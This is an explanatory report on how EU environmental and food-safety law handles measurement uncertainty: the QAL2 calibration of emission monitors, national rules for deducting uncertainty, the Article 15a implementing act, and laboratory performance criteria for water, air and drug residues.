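The factor of 0.976 determines how strict the test is. If the differences follow a normal distribution, half of all samples of 15 have a standard deviation below 0.976 times the true one. A monitor whose real scatter is exactly at the cap therefore has an even chance of passing. One with 20 percent more scatter than allowed passes about 19 percent of the time, and one with 20 percent less passes about 89 percent. An operator who wants to be fairly sure of passing needs an instrument well within the cap.

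Discarding outliers makes the test somewhat easier to pass. Both the English and the Irish guidance let the laboratory discard a pair if its difference is more than two standard deviations from the mean. About four in ten sets of pairs will contain such a pair even when nothing is wrong, and discarding it lowers s_D. Laboratories are advised to take a few extra pairs so that 15 remain.

The test also attributes all of the scatter to the monitor, as Graham (2021) points out in *The European Union’s Large Combustion Plant BREF*, an article written for the energy company Uniper. Some of the scatter comes from the reference method, and sloppy reference measurements could make a good monitor fail, so the operator has a reason to hire a careful laboratory. But this incentive applies only to scatter. If the laboratory reads 10 percent low every time, calibration gives the monitor the same bias,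 and the monitor can still pass because its readings stay close to the laboratory's.

Regulators have found the 10 percent cap too strict for carbon monoxide. The English guidance describes it as difficult to achieve in practice and the risks of a looser figure as low, so laboratories may use 20 percent in the variability test. Ireland also allows 20 percent in that test but keeps 10 percent for the deduction. This is a sensible way to relax the cap, because operators can use a noisier monitor but cannot subtract more from its readings.

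### Keeping the monitor within the cap

QAL3 is the operator's own routine check. Typically every eight days to a month, the operator feeds the monitor a gas containing none of the pollutant and another with a known concentration, and plots the readings on a control chart. If they drift past a set line, the monitor needs adjustment or repair. An accredited laboratory carries out the annual surveillance test, using at least five parallel measurements to apply a more lenient version of the variability test and check whether the old calibration is still valid. A full QAL2 is required at least every five years, or every three for Irish incinerators, and also after a failed annual test or a major change to the plant.

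The Irish agency warns that a plant may have to stop if its monitor fails QAL2 and it has no other working monitor, and recommends having a backup. England allows operators six months to investigate, repair and retest a monitor that fails.

The directive also limits missing data, so operators cannot avoid the checks by leaving the monitor out of service. At a combustion plant, a day is invalid if more than three hourly averages are lost to faults or maintenance, and after more than ten such days in a year the authority must require the operator to make the monitor more reliable. An incinerator may discard no more than five half-hourly averages in a day and ten daily averages in a year.

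### Why the caps get harder to meet as limits fall

Permits now often set lower limits than the annexes because they have to follow EU conclusions on the best available techniques for each industry. The conclusions for large combustion plants have applied to existing plants since August 2021. Graham notes that the quality checks depend on the daily limit, so they become harder to pass when the limit falls. If the limit for NOx drops from 200 to 100, the largest s_D that passes drops from 19.9 to 10.0. The monitor in the example, with an s_D of 11.3, would then fail unless its scatter had also fallen.

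Scatter falls as emissions fall, but usually by a smaller proportion. Some errors, such as drift in the zero point or interference from another gas, stay about the same size however much of the pollutant the stack contains. An error of 10 mg/m³ is 5 percent of a reading of 200 mg/m³ but 50 percent of a reading of 20 mg/m³.

The best evidence on the size of the problem comes from INERIS, a French public institute that runs a test loop with 12 sampling ports. Teams from different laboratories measure the same gas there at the same time, each using the reference method. Speziale shows a curve fitted to one week's results for carbon monoxide, with a relative uncertainty of 433 × C^−0.774 percent, where C is the concentration in mg/m³. The uncertainty is 21 percent (10.5 mg/m³) at a concentration of 50 mg/m³ and 73 percent (7.3 mg/m³) at 10 mg/m³, so an 80 percent drop in concentration reduces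 the absolute uncertainty by only about 30 percent.

INERIS compared its findings with the uncertainty that the standards allow for the reference methods:

| Pollutant | Incinerator's daily limit (mg/m³) | Uncertainty allowed for the reference method | Uncertainty found at that limit | Lowest limit at which the method meets its standard (mg/m³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOx | 200 | 10% | 6% | 75 |
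| CO | 50 | 6% | 12% | 120 |
| Organic carbon | 10 | 15% | 30% | 50 |
| Dust | 10 | 20% | 60% | 50 |
| HCl | 10 | 30% | 100% | 50 |

Only the reference method for NOx had a low enough uncertainty at the current limit. For dust and HCl, the reference method was less certain than the directive allows the monitor to be, although the monitor is calibrated against it. Even a reference method that meets the standard for SO₂ can have an uncertainty of 20 percent, which is the monitor's entire cap.

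Waste industry associations commissioned the study while the EU was revising the conclusions for incinerators, and they had an interest in showing that low limits were hard to measure. There is little doubt about the pattern, however, because Brinkmann and colleagues, who work for the European Commission, also report that relative uncertainty rises as emissions fall. They also report that comparisons between laboratories usually show more uncertainty than calculations, which leave out sampling and human error. Graham, also writing for an operator, expects that existing reference methods may not meet the requirements at the lowest of the new emission levels.

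When reference results disagree this much, a monitor's calibration depends heavily on who did it and when. Speziale describes a mercury monitor reading 2.2 µg/m³. At that reading, the reference method measured 2 and 3 µg/m³ during QAL2, but about 7 µg/m³ in the annual test ten months later.

Monitors are also hard to calibrate at very clean plants. A laboratory needs readings at different concentrations to fit a calibration line, but it may not ask the operator to pollute more to get them. If all the readings lie close to zero, their scatter determines the slope. One dust monitor in Speziale's presentation passed the variability test with a slope of about −0.95, meaning that its signal tended to fall as the measured dust rose. With a dust limit of 10 mg/m³, the test allows an s_D of up to 1.5, so in a stack with less than 1 mg/m³ of dust, even a monitor that did not respond to dust at all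 could pass. A monitor can therefore pass because its errors were small compared with the limit during the test, even if it would not register a torn filter.

For gases, laboratories can get around this by adding calibration points from bottled gas, one at zero and one at the limit, but there is no equivalent for dust. Under the English guidance, a plant whose dust monitor cannot be calibrated can use the factory setting. The output is then treated as indicative, and the plant needs a new QAL2 if seven daily averages in a row exceed 2.5 mg/m³.

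When emission limits fall, regulators can demand better instruments, where these exist, or raise the percentage of uncertainty they allow. England has raised it for dust. Where the limit is 5 mg/m³ or less, the variability test may use 50 percent instead of 30. That allows an uncertainty of 2.5 mg/m³ at a limit of 5 mg/m³, not much less than the 3 mg/m³ allowed at a limit of 10 mg/m³.

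## Should plants deduct the permitted maximum or the uncertainty they achieve?

The caps on uncertainty in the Industrial Emissions Directive do not settle how much an operator should subtract when its monitor is better than the law requires. If the cap is 20 percent of the limit and the monitor achieves 8 percent, the operator could subtract either figure. The choice affects how much the plant can emit and whether its operator gains from a noisy instrument.

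An authority can subtract the fixed maximum from every plant's readings, or the uncertainty each plant achieves, or whichever is smaller. Suppose the limit is 100, the maximum is 20 and the plant's true level is 110. If errors are unbiased and normally distributed, and the operator states U honestly, the plant's chances of passing a single test are:

| Amount deducted | U = 8 | U = 20 | U = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
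| Fixed maximum | 99% | 84% | 69% |
| Achieved uncertainty, no cap | 31% | 84% | 93% |
| Smaller of the two | 31% | 84% | 69% |

If plants deduct a fixed maximum, every reading up to 120 passes, whatever the instrument, just as it would under the face-value rule with a limit of 120 instead of 100. Noise no longer moves the cutoff, so a plant at 110 does best with a precise monitor. The drawback is that this plant almost never fails, even though it is 10 percent over its limit.

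Deducting the achieved uncertainty takes most of that gift away, because the plant with a U of 8 now passes only 31 percent of its tests. But the operator can get back to 84 percent by letting U rise to 20. If there is no cap, a U of 40 is better still. Taking the smaller figure stops the reward at the cap, and beyond it more noise hurts this plant. (A plant above 120 would still gain from noise, but its chance of passing would stay below one half.)

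The smaller-of-the-two rule restores a reward for noise, but the reward is smaller than it looks for an operator who wants to pass reliably. To pass 95 percent of tests under this rule, a plant can run at 101.3 with a U of 8 and at 103.2 with a U of 20, so the noisier monitor lets it emit more by only about 2 percent of the limit. Under the fixed maximum, the same plant could run at 113.3 with the good monitor. So even if every operator chose the noisiest monitor allowed under the smaller-of-the-two rule, plants aiming for a 95 percent pass rate would emit less than they could with good monitors and a fixed deduction.

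For the same instrument, the smaller-of-the-two rule is never more lenient than the fixed maximum, even if the operator overstates U. If the true U is 8 and the operator reports 20, the plant at 110 passes 99 percent of the time, exactly as it would with the fixed maximum. But the rule requires the authority to check the stated U and gives operators less reason to buy good monitors.

The best argument for deducting a fixed maximum is that lawmakers know in advance what every plant will deduct and can allow for it when they set the limit. If they want no reading above 100 to pass and the deduction is 20 percent of the limit, they can set the limit at 83.3. Plants would then face a cutoff of 100 and have a reason to measure precisely.

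This only works if whoever sets the limits accounts for the deduction. For waste incinerators in the EU, nobody seems to have done so. Waste Management World's *The unsaid of the waste incineration BREF BAT conclusions*, an article critical of the process, notes that the emission levels in the EU's conclusions on best available techniques include no information on uncertainty. The EU bureau that drafted the conclusions held that setting permit limits and checking compliance were matters for the member states. A national authority could still choose to lower the permit limit to offset the deduction.

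### England and Wales: the laboratory's figure, up to a maximum

The Environment Agency, the regulator for England, follows the smaller-of-the-two rule for periodic tests. Under *Monitoring stack emissions*, it uses the laboratory's own U up to a maximum for each pollutant. If the laboratory states more, the agency deducts only the maximum and investigates why the figure is so high. The maximums are percentages of the reading, so the highest reading that can pass is the limit divided by one minus the percentage. Some examples:

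| Pollutant | Maximum U | Basis for the maximum | Highest passing reading, as a share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon monoxide | 6% | European standard | 106% |
| Nitrogen oxides | 10% | European standard | 111% |
| Sulfur dioxide | 15% or 20%, depending on the method | European standards | 118% or 125% |
| Dust | 20% | European standard | 125% |
| Dioxins and furans | 30% | European standard | 143% |
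| Mercury | 30% | Figures that laboratories use | 143% |
| Formaldehyde | 40% | European standard | 167% |

For dust and formaldehyde, the percentages apply to limits of 5 mg/m³ and above. Below that, the agency allows a fixed 1 mg/m³ for dust and 2 mg/m³ for formaldehyde. With a limit of 2 mg/m³, a dust reading of 3 mg/m³ or a formaldehyde reading of 4 mg/m³ can pass.

Below the maximum, a less certain result still allows a larger deduction. For example, a plant might have a dust reading of 12 mg/m³ against a limit of 10. If the laboratory states an uncertainty of 15 percent, the adjusted value is 10.2 and the agency is likely to treat it as a breach. If it states 20 percent, the adjusted value is 9.6 and the plant passes. The agency's promise to investigate high figures does not cover this case, because 20 percent is within the maximum.

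For sulfur dioxide, one standard method has a maximum permitted uncertainty of 15 percent and another has 20 percent. Where a permit accepts both, an operator near the emission limit has a reason to prefer the less certain method.

The mercury maximum is also a little circular, because the agency derived it from the uncertainties that monitoring organizations apply. It did the same for cadmium, thallium and other metals. A single laboratory could not move such a maximum much, but if laboratories generally state cautiously high uncertainties, the maximum will be generous too.

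For combustion processes, the laboratory also has to add an uncertainty that is not in the table, from correcting the result to a standard oxygen content, and the agency accepts a correspondingly higher total. If the gas contains 11 percent oxygen and the oxygen reading has a U of 6 percent, the correction adds an uncertainty of about 6.6 percent. Combining this with 10 percent for nitrogen oxides as the root of the sum of squares gives 12 percent.

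### The Netherlands: a deduction that shrinks with more sampling

Brinkmann and colleagues describe the Dutch rules for periodic tests, which subtract U/√n from the average of n measurements because averaging reduces independent errors by a factor of √n.

The effect on a plant over its limit is large. Take the plant at 110 again, with a U of 20 for each measurement:

| Number of measurements averaged | Full U deducted from the average | U/√n deducted |
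|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 84% |
| 3 | 96% | 60% |
| 9 | 99.8% | 16% |

If the authority deducts the full U from an average, more sampling helps the violator, because the average settles near 110 while the cutoff stays at 120. Under the Dutch rule, the cutoff moves toward the limit as the number of measurements grows. With sixteen measurements, this plant would have only a 2.5 percent chance of passing.

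Dividing U by √n works only if someone other than the operator fixes n, the number of measurements, since a plant over its limit would always choose a single measurement. The errors must also be at least roughly independent. Three samples that one team takes on one day with the same equipment share any calibration error, and averaging does not remove it. If all of the error were shared, the Dutch deduction for three measurements would be too small, and a plant exactly at its limit would pass 87 percent of the time instead of the intended 97.5 percent. This would disadvantage operators modestly, and the authority could avoid it by dividing only the random part of U by √n.

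### Other countries

CEN's comparison of national rules shows how much countries differ in the uncertainty they accept from continuous monitors where the directive has no cap, though they do not necessarily deduct that amount. For ammonia, most of the national figures are 40 percent, but one is 30. One country accepts 40 percent below 20 mg/m³ and 10 percent above it, so the permitted uncertainty drops from almost 8 mg/m³ to about 2 as the concentration passes 20. For methane and nitrous oxide, the figures are either 20 or 40 percent. An authority that deducted 20 percent of the limit would pass methane readings up to 120 percent of the limit, while one that deducted 40 percent would pass readings up to 140 percent.

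Most EU countries subtract uncertainty in the operator's favor, according to *Verordnungsentwurf über die Überprüfung der Einhaltung des Emissionsgrenzwerts unter Berücksichtigung der Messunsicherheit* (2023), the Polish Ministry of Climate and Environment's impact assessment for a draft regulation. They differ in whether they subtract one standard deviation or the expanded uncertainty (U), which is about twice as large, and in whether they take a percentage of the reading or of the limit. If U is 8 and the limit is 100, a plant passes at readings up to about 104 when the authority subtracts one standard deviation, and up to 108 when it subtracts U. Subtracting one standard deviation instead of U lowers the confidence needed to find a breach from 97.5 to about 84 percent.

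Poland already had deduction rules, taken from the directive, for combustion plants, waste incinerators and titanium dioxide producers, but none for limits based on the EU's conclusions on best available techniques. The draft regulation was meant to add these for continuous monitoring at an estimated 820 installations, by setting a deduction method and maximum values for the uncertainty. The ministry expected no effect on citizens or households. This is hard to reconcile with the draft's purpose, because a deduction raises the highest reading that passes.

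One detail of the Polish draft is worth copying because it made plants meet a standard of measurement before they could benefit fully from measurement uncertainty. From January 2024, only plants whose monitoring systems met the new requirements could deduct under the new rules. Until the others adapted their systems, they could deduct only to the limited extent that the older rules allowed.

### Article 15a and the Commission's proposed method

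The EU tried to end these differences when it revised the directive in 2024. Under the new Article 15a, corrections to measurements may not exceed "the measurement uncertainty of the measuring method". The article also required the European Commission to adopt an implementing act, a binding set of detailed rules, by 1 September 2026. For emissions to both air and water, the act was to establish how authorities determine validated averages and how they account for uncertainty and how often emissions exceed the limits.

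When the Commission first proposed the article in 2022, the European Environmental Bureau (EEB), a network of environmental groups, responded cautiously. Its *IED and PRTR revision NGO Preliminary assessment* (2022) noted that the Commission had recognized the problem of differing approaches to uncertainty but left the details for later. Those details would matter more under the same proposal, because it required authorities to set the strictest limits that a plant could meet with the best available techniques. Plants would then run closer to their limits, where the deduction more often determines whether they are found compliant.

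The article's wording could be read as allowing a fixed maximum, because a "measuring method" can have a general uncertainty, such as the largest its standard accepts. That figure may be well above what a particular laboratory achieves. Speziale and Robinson pointed out in Envirotech Online that the text should strictly have referred to the uncertainty of the measured results.

The European Commission, too, proposed in a letter of November 2024 that plants deduct the expanded uncertainty of the measured value instead of the maximum permissible uncertainty. The maximum would serve only to check whether a measurement is good enough to use. The letter asked national authorities and other interested parties to comment on what the method should cover.

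Deducting the uncertainty achieved would cut the deduction considerably for continuous monitors. The nitrogen oxides monitor in the earlier QAL2 example had a limit of 200 mg/m³ and a cap of 40 mg/m³ on uncertainty. Its differences from the reference method had a standard deviation of 11.3 mg/m³, which multiplied by 1.96 gives a U of about 22 mg/m³. The highest monthly average that passes would therefore fall from 240 to 222 mg/m³. For the large combustion plant described earlier, the most it could emit above the limit would drop from 128 tonnes a year to about 71.

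The letter is less clear about what happens when U exceeds the maximum, which it lists among the cases the method should settle. For low concentrations, where the problem is most common, it proposes that the compliance report record the excess and that national authorities decide whether to take it into account. For example, INERIS found an uncertainty of 100 percent for the hydrogen chloride reference method at the incinerator limit of 10 mg/m³. If a plant could deduct all of that, a reading of 20 mg/m³ would pass, whereas under the directive's cap of 40 percent of the limit, the highest passing reading would be 14 mg/m³. The English solution of deducting the maximum and investigating the excess would close this gap without invalidating the measurement.

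For periodic tests, the Commission proposes to assess the average of the samples "after subtraction of measurement uncertainty". If that means subtracting the full U from each sample, a plant at 110 with a U of 20 would pass 96 percent of its three-sample tests, compared with 60 percent under the Dutch rule. A common EU method could then be looser than the national one it replaced. The letter also leaves the calculation of U for periodic tests to the laboratories, on the grounds that accredited laboratories already have procedures for it. Those that make cautious assumptions would therefore continue to produce larger deductions than others.

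Article 15a also affects plants covered by both the directive's general permit rules and its special chapters on combustion and waste incineration. Under normal conditions, if such a plant shows that it meets its permit limit for a pollutant under the general rules, it also counts as meeting the special chapter's limit. For these plants, the new method would largely replace the fixed percentages in the annexes.

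### Can QAL2 supply the uncertainty?

To deduct the uncertainty a monitor achieves, plants need an estimate of it. The Commission proposes using, for now, the QAL2 variability test, which compares the monitor with a reference method in at least 15 pairs of measurements. Speziale and Robinson had already rejected this approach in 2022. They argued that the uncertainty of a continuous result has to include the uncertainty of the reference method, the monitor and the quality assurance procedures, and that the standard deviation from QAL2 does not capture all of it.

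In a footnote to the letter, the Commission accepts that QAL2 does not give a monitor's true uncertainty, but says that no existing standard offers a complete calculation for continuous measurements. It calls QAL2 the most pragmatic option and proposes to replace it once a European standard provides something better.

The QAL2 figure can be too high or too low. It can be too high because it includes random errors in the reference measurements, which mostly average out when the laboratory fits the calibration line. Suppose the reference method for nitrogen oxides has a U of 20 mg/m³, all of it random. Its standard deviation is then 10.2, and a monitor with a scatter of only √(11.3² − 10.2²), or about 5, would produce the 11.3 in the example. The operator would deduct 22 for a monitor whose own U is about 10. The QAL2 figure can be too low because it excludes any bias the monitor acquires from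 its calibration and any drift after the test.

Chance would also affect the deduction, because a standard deviation from 15 pairs is a rough estimate. A monitor with a true U of 22 would get a result between 14 and 30 in 95 percent of tests. Two identical plants could have quite different deductions until their next calibration, which may be three or five years away.

The proposal would also change what operators want from QAL2. Where the deduction is fixed, the test only decides whether the monitor passes, so the operator wants a low standard deviation. If the result also sets the deduction, an operator near the limit wants the highest standard deviation that still passes. In the example, the monitor passes with a standard deviation of up to 19.9, which would bring a deduction of 39 instead of 22. Using a less careful reference laboratory could raise the standard deviation, and so could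 keeping an outlier that the laboratory would otherwise discard.

Aiming for the pass mark is risky, because a plant whose monitor fails may have to repeat the test or shut down. But an authority could remove most of the temptation by basing the deduction on pooled results from many monitors of the same type, so that no operator's own test had much effect on it. The deduction would then have some of the predictability of a fixed maximum, but would be smaller.

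### The implementing act

The Commission hired the consultancy Logika Group to help develop the method. It set a deadline of 8 December 2024 for first comments and planned a second round of comments on a draft, with interviews and a workshop, for the second quarter of 2025.

Searches on 6 December 2026, three months after the legal deadline, found no adopted act, no published draft, and no responses to either from industry or environmental groups. The act may exist, because the searches did not include a direct check of the EU's legal database or its register of committee documents. VDI Wissensforum's *Immissionsschutz aktuell*, the program of a German engineering conference, listed a talk for 17 November 2026 on the act and its treatment of uncertainty in periodic and continuous measurements, but the listing does not show whether the Commission had adopted the act.

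Even after adoption, some plants could keep their present national deduction for another decade if further amendments to the directive pass. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would apply Article 15a to existing plants when authorities grant or update their permits in specified circumstances, and by 1 September 2036 at the latest. The member states agreed this text as their negotiating position in June 2026, but it still needed the European Parliament's agreement.

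## What minimum performance does EU law demand of laboratories?

EU laws on water, outdoor air and food residues set minimum precision and sensitivity for measurement methods, and a laboratory normally cannot use a method that falls short to produce official results. These laws are stricter than the caps on chimney monitors, which limit how much an operator may subtract for uncertainty but still allow the result to count.

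Sensitivity needs its own rule because an insensitive method can miss a pollutant. The laboratory then reports a result below its limit of quantification, the lowest concentration it can measure acceptably, and a reader can easily take that to mean the water is clean.

### Rivers and lakes

*Commission Directive 2009/90/EC* (2009) sets the minimum for rivers, lakes and other natural waters. It ties the requirements to the environmental quality standard, the concentration of a pollutant that a water body should not exceed. A method's expanded uncertainty, U (k = 2), may be at most 50 percent at the level of the standard, and its limit of quantification may be at most 30 percent of the standard. If the standard is 10 µg/L, U can be up to 5 µg/L at that concentration, and the laboratory must be able to quantify concentrations as low as 3 µg/L.

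A U of 50 percent is less lax than it looks because many of the standards apply to annual averages. With twelve monthly samples and independent errors, a U of 5 for each sample becomes 5/√12, or about 1.4, for the average. The directive limits U but has no decision rule, so it doesn't settle whether an authority may subtract U from a measured result.

Under the deduction rule, a client near the limit gains if the laboratory overstates U. Setting a maximum U that laboratories must meet to qualify creates the opposite incentive. A laboratory with a true U of 60 percent is tempted to understate it, perhaps by leaving out a source of error. The directive therefore requires laboratories to take part in proficiency tests, in which an organizer sends the same sample to many laboratories and compares their results. They must also analyze reference materials, which have known concentrations. The tests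 and materials must cover concentrations like those in real monitoring, because a laboratory that does well at high concentrations may do badly near the standard.

National authorities choose these laboratories, not the factories and farms that may cause the pollution. The member state answers to the EU for the condition of its waters, so it is both the regulated party and the one that arranges the test. If a river fails, the state may have to tighten permits or pay for a clean-up, which gives it a reason to prefer a method that detects little pollution.

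Member states have reported poor results despite that temptation. In their figures for 2021, only 38 percent of surface water bodies had good chemical status, according to *Directive (EU) 2026/805* (2026), which amended several water laws. These figures cannot show how many more water bodies would have failed with better methods.

### Results below the limit of quantification

A laboratory that finds less than its limit of quantification has no reliable number to report, but the authority needs one to calculate an average. Entering zero would reward insensitive methods, because they would make rivers look cleaner. Entering the full limit would make clean rivers look polluted. Directive 2009/90/EC sets such results, often called non-detects, to half the limit of quantification. If that limit is 3, a non-detect counts as 1.5, which differs from the true concentration by at most about 1.5, or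 15 percent of a standard of 10.

With a less sensitive method, the same rule could hide a violation. Suppose the standard is still 10 but the limit of quantification is 12. Every result below 12 counts as 6, so a river with a concentration of 11 all year would have a calculated average of 6 and appear to meet the standard easily.

Two further provisions prevent the authority from recording this as a pass. Under Directive 2009/90/EC, it must report an average below the limit of quantification as "less than limit of quantification", so it reports "less than 12" for the river instead of 6. The European Union's *Directive 2008/105/EC* (2008), as amended in 2013, requires the authority to leave such a result out of its assessment of the water body's overall chemical status when even the best affordable method has a limit of quantification above the standard. The 2026 amendments did not change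 this provision.

Leaving a substance out of the assessment is nearly as good for a river's status as finding the substance within its standard. Under the EU's "one out, all out" principle, a single substance above its standard is enough to deny a water body good status, and a substance that the authority leaves out cannot count against it.

The next table shows how much the method matters for a river whose pollutant concentration is 14 for six months and 7.5 for the other six. Its true average is 10.75, above the standard of 10. The laboratory takes one sample a month and makes no other errors.

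| Limit of quantification | Value entered for the six cleaner months | Calculated average | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.5 (measured) | 10.75 | Exceeds the standard |
| 8 | 4 | 9 | Meets the standard |
| 12 | 6 | 10, reported as "less than 12" | Left out |

The method with a limit of quantification of 8 gives the most misleading outcome, because the authority records a pass. The exclusion does not apply, since that limit is below the standard and the average of 9 is above the limit. The requirement to be able to measure 30 percent of the standard protects the river, but it has an exception for pollutants that no available method can measure that well.

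Some standards apply to the sum of a group of substances, and for these the directive sets each non-detect to zero. If it used half the limit of quantification instead, a clean sample tested for 25 substances would score 12.5 times that limit. But counting non-detects as zero again favors insensitive methods. If each of the 25 were present at 2 ng/L, a laboratory that could measure 1 ng/L would report a total of 50 ng/L, and one that could measure only 3 ng/L would report zero. This matters because the 2026 amendments add a standard for the sum of 25 PFAS, the long-lived industrial compounds known as "forever chemicals". The 2009 directive does not explain how its 30 percent rule applies to the members of a group.

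### When no method is good enough

Where no method meets the criteria, Directive 2009/90/EC requires member states to use the "best available techniques not entailing excessive costs". Some exception is necessary, because without one a state could not lawfully monitor a pollutant whose standard was below what chemists could measure. Monitoring with a poor method is still useful because it will detect gross pollution.

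The cost test is the weak point. The directive does not define "excessive", and the state that would have to pay for cleaning up the river also judges whether a better method is too expensive. The state could save money on both the method and the cleanup by deciding that it is.

Directive 2008/105/EC provides a partial check by requiring states to publish, in their river basin management plans, their limits of quantification and how their methods compare with the criteria. Readers can then see when one country measures a pollutant at a tenth of the standard while its neighbor says it cannot. The directive also prevents states from avoiding the criteria by testing a different material. For instance, a state may look for a pollutant in sediment instead of fish only if its method for sediment meets the criteria. If no method meets the criteria for any of the permitted materials, the state's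 method for its chosen material must perform at least as well as the method for the material the directive prescribes.

The exception is likely to matter more from the end of 2027, when standards for 25 newly listed substances and revised standards for 14 others take effect. If a standard falls from 10 to 1, the required limit of quantification falls from 3 to 0.3. Directive 2026/805 acknowledges that the methods on the market are "not always sensitive enough", and the Commission must report by November 2027 on options for a joint EU monitoring facility that member states could use voluntarily. The facility would help states that cannot afford the best equipment and weaken the excuse of those that prefer not to buy it, although a state with something to hide could still decline to use it.

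The 2026 directive is stricter for pollutants that the EU is only considering regulating. The European Chemicals Agency has to propose a maximum acceptable limit of quantification for each candidate on the surface water and groundwater "watch lists". Member states monitor these substances to find out how widespread they are. Without such a limit, insensitive methods could repeatedly miss a pollutant, and the EU could conclude that it was rare and needed no standard.

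Poor methods can also weaken the standard itself. The EU's groundwater limits for pesticides, 0.1 µg/L for a single substance and 0.5 µg/L for the total, date from the 1980s. According to the 2026 directive, the sensitivity of the methods available at the time constrained these values, so they may not protect people and the environment well enough. The Commission must now consider revising them. If lawmakers will not set a limit below what laboratories can measure, an industry that expects to be regulated has little reason to help develop a more sensitive method.

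### Drinking water

The drinking water rules in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2020/2184* (2020) also require a limit of quantification of 30 percent of the legal limit or less, but they set a separate maximum U for each substance. Three examples:

| Substance | Legal limit | Maximum U, as a share of the limit | Maximum U | Highest permitted limit of quantification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arsenic | 10 µg/L | 30% | 3 µg/L | 3 µg/L |
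| Benzene | 1 µg/L | 40% | 0.4 µg/L | 0.3 µg/L |
| Nitrate | 50 mg/L | 15% | 7.5 mg/L | 15 mg/L |

The directive adds that this uncertainty "shall not be used as an additional tolerance" to the limits. That amounts to a face-value rule with a cap on uncertainty. Water with an arsenic reading of 11 µg/L fails, whereas an authority that subtracted the maximum U would accept readings up to 13 µg/L.

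The party with something to gain here is often the water supplier, which in many countries arranges much of the routine testing and has to pay for treatment if the water fails. A supplier that hires a less precise laboratory gets no extra allowance, but its results scatter more, by an amount that depends on how high a U the directive allows. For pesticides, the maximum is nominally 30 percent of the limit, but this figure is only indicative, and the directive allows up to 80 percent for some pesticides. If errors follow a normal distribution, a supplier 20 percent over the limit passes 9 percent of its tests when U is 30 percent and 31 percent when U is 80 percent. For a supplier 20 percent under the limit, false fails likewise rise from 9 to 31 percent. Suppliers with good water therefore have a strong reason to pay for precision, as they do under any face-value rule.

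The allowance for substances that are difficult to measure is narrower than the one for rivers. If a laboratory cannot achieve a U of 50 percent for benzo(a)pyrene, a carcinogen found in soot and tar, it must choose the best available technique, and U may not exceed 60 percent. This fixed limit leaves less room for argument about cost.

### Outdoor air

Governments run most of the stations that measure outdoor air, and the EU holds them responsible when the air is too polluted. The European Union's *Data quality objectives*, an annex to its older air quality directive, sets different requirements for fixed stations and for "indicative" measurements, which are less precise and may cover only part of the year:

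| Pollutant | Maximum uncertainty, fixed stations | Maximum uncertainty, indicative measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen dioxide | 15% | 25% |
| Benzene | 25% | 30% |
| Fine particles and lead | 25% | 50% |

Both kinds of measurement must capture at least 90 percent of the data during the periods they cover, so that an authority cannot use equipment breakdowns to leave out its most polluted days. Indicative measurements of nitrogen dioxide or particles need to cover only 14 percent of the year, or about 51 days, so the choice of days could affect the result more than the instrument does.

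A successor, Directive (EU) 2024/2881, sets its own data quality objectives in Annex V. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2881* lists 11 December 2026 as the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

Under the new directive, governments will have to use models or indicative measurements, as well as fixed stations, wherever pollution exceeds a limit. This could let them pick the most favorable result. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1208* (2026), which takes effect after a transition period, removes much of that choice. Governments must include an indicative measurement in their assessment if it shows an exceedance, but may leave it out if it shows none. A model that shows clean air cannot overrule a fixed station that shows an exceedance in the area the station represents, and the government must then assess whether the model needs a review.

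This asymmetry makes noise less attractive to a government whose air is slightly cleaner than the limit. Suppose the limit for nitrogen dioxide is 40 µg/m³ and the true level is 36. A fixed station with a U of 15 percent of the limit has a 9 percent chance of wrongly showing a level above the limit, and an indicative measurement with a U of 25 percent has a 21 percent chance. The government cannot dismiss an indicative reading above the limit on the grounds that the instrument was cheap. It might respond by buying a better instrument or placing cheap ones only where it expects clean air.

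### Drug residues in food

When meat, milk and eggs are tested for veterinary drugs, an authority takes the sample and sends it to an official laboratory it has designated, so the farmer or trader who would suffer from a bad result does not choose the method. Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/808 sets the laboratories' performance criteria. At a concentration of 100 µg/kg, for example, results for the same material on different days may have a standard deviation of at most 25 percent, and to limit bias, their average must lie within 20 percent of the true value.

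The regulation treats uncertainty in opposite ways at the two stages of testing. Screening is a quick test to find suspect samples. Its detection capability, CCβ, is the lowest concentration that the test misses at most 5 percent of the time. For a permitted drug, CCβ may not exceed the legal limit. Confirmation is a more thorough test that can lead to penalties. Its decision limit, CCα, is the reading at which the laboratory can conclude that a sample breaks the rules, with at most a 5 percent risk of being wrong. For a permitted drug, CCα is the legal limit plus 1.64 times the standard uncertainty, u.

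With a legal limit of 100 µg/kg and normally distributed errors, the readings that trigger action are:

| Standard uncertainty, u (µg/kg) | Screening: sample becomes suspect at | Confirmation: sample fails at |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84 | 116 |
| 25 | 59 | 141 |

A noisy screening test creates extra work for the laboratory because it flags 67 percent of harmless samples at 70 µg/kg, compared with 9 percent for the precise test, and each flagged sample needs confirmation. In confirmation, noise benefits the offender, as it does under any deduction rule. A sample at 120 µg/kg passes 36 percent of the time with the precise method and 80 percent of the time with the noisy one. The performance criteria keep that rate from rising above 80 percent, but they still allow a large gap between a good laboratory and one that barely qualifies.

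For some banned drugs, the regulation caps the decision limit (CCα). The antibiotic chloramphenicol has a "reference point for action" of 0.15 µg/kg, and a laboratory's CCα must be at or below it. A laboratory therefore cannot use a method so noisy that its CCα exceeds 0.15. This protects consumers better than a cap on uncertainty because it directly limits the highest reading that can escape action.

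### The 50 percent default for pesticides

For pesticide residues in food, the Commission's guidance to official laboratories recommends that authorities subtract 50 percent of the reading as the expanded measurement uncertainty (U), whichever laboratory did the test. The figure comes from proficiency tests, which show how much results for the same sample vary between laboratories. A laboratory must first show that its own U is no higher than 50 percent.

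Suppose the legal limit is 1 mg/kg and a batch of peppers measures 1.8 mg/kg. If each laboratory subtracted its own uncertainty, one with a U of 20 percent would get 1.44 and fail the batch, while one with a U of 50 percent would get 0.9 and pass it. If both used the default uncertainty instead, the batch would pass at both.

The default has the same drawback as any fixed maximum. It lets every reading up to twice the limit pass. If the authority subtracts the precise laboratory's own U, a batch with a true level of 1.5 mg/kg has about a 5 percent chance of passing there. With the default, the chance is more than 99.9 percent. The guidance allows a smaller deduction if the residue might also be dangerous in the short term, which keeps the most serious cases from benefiting fully.

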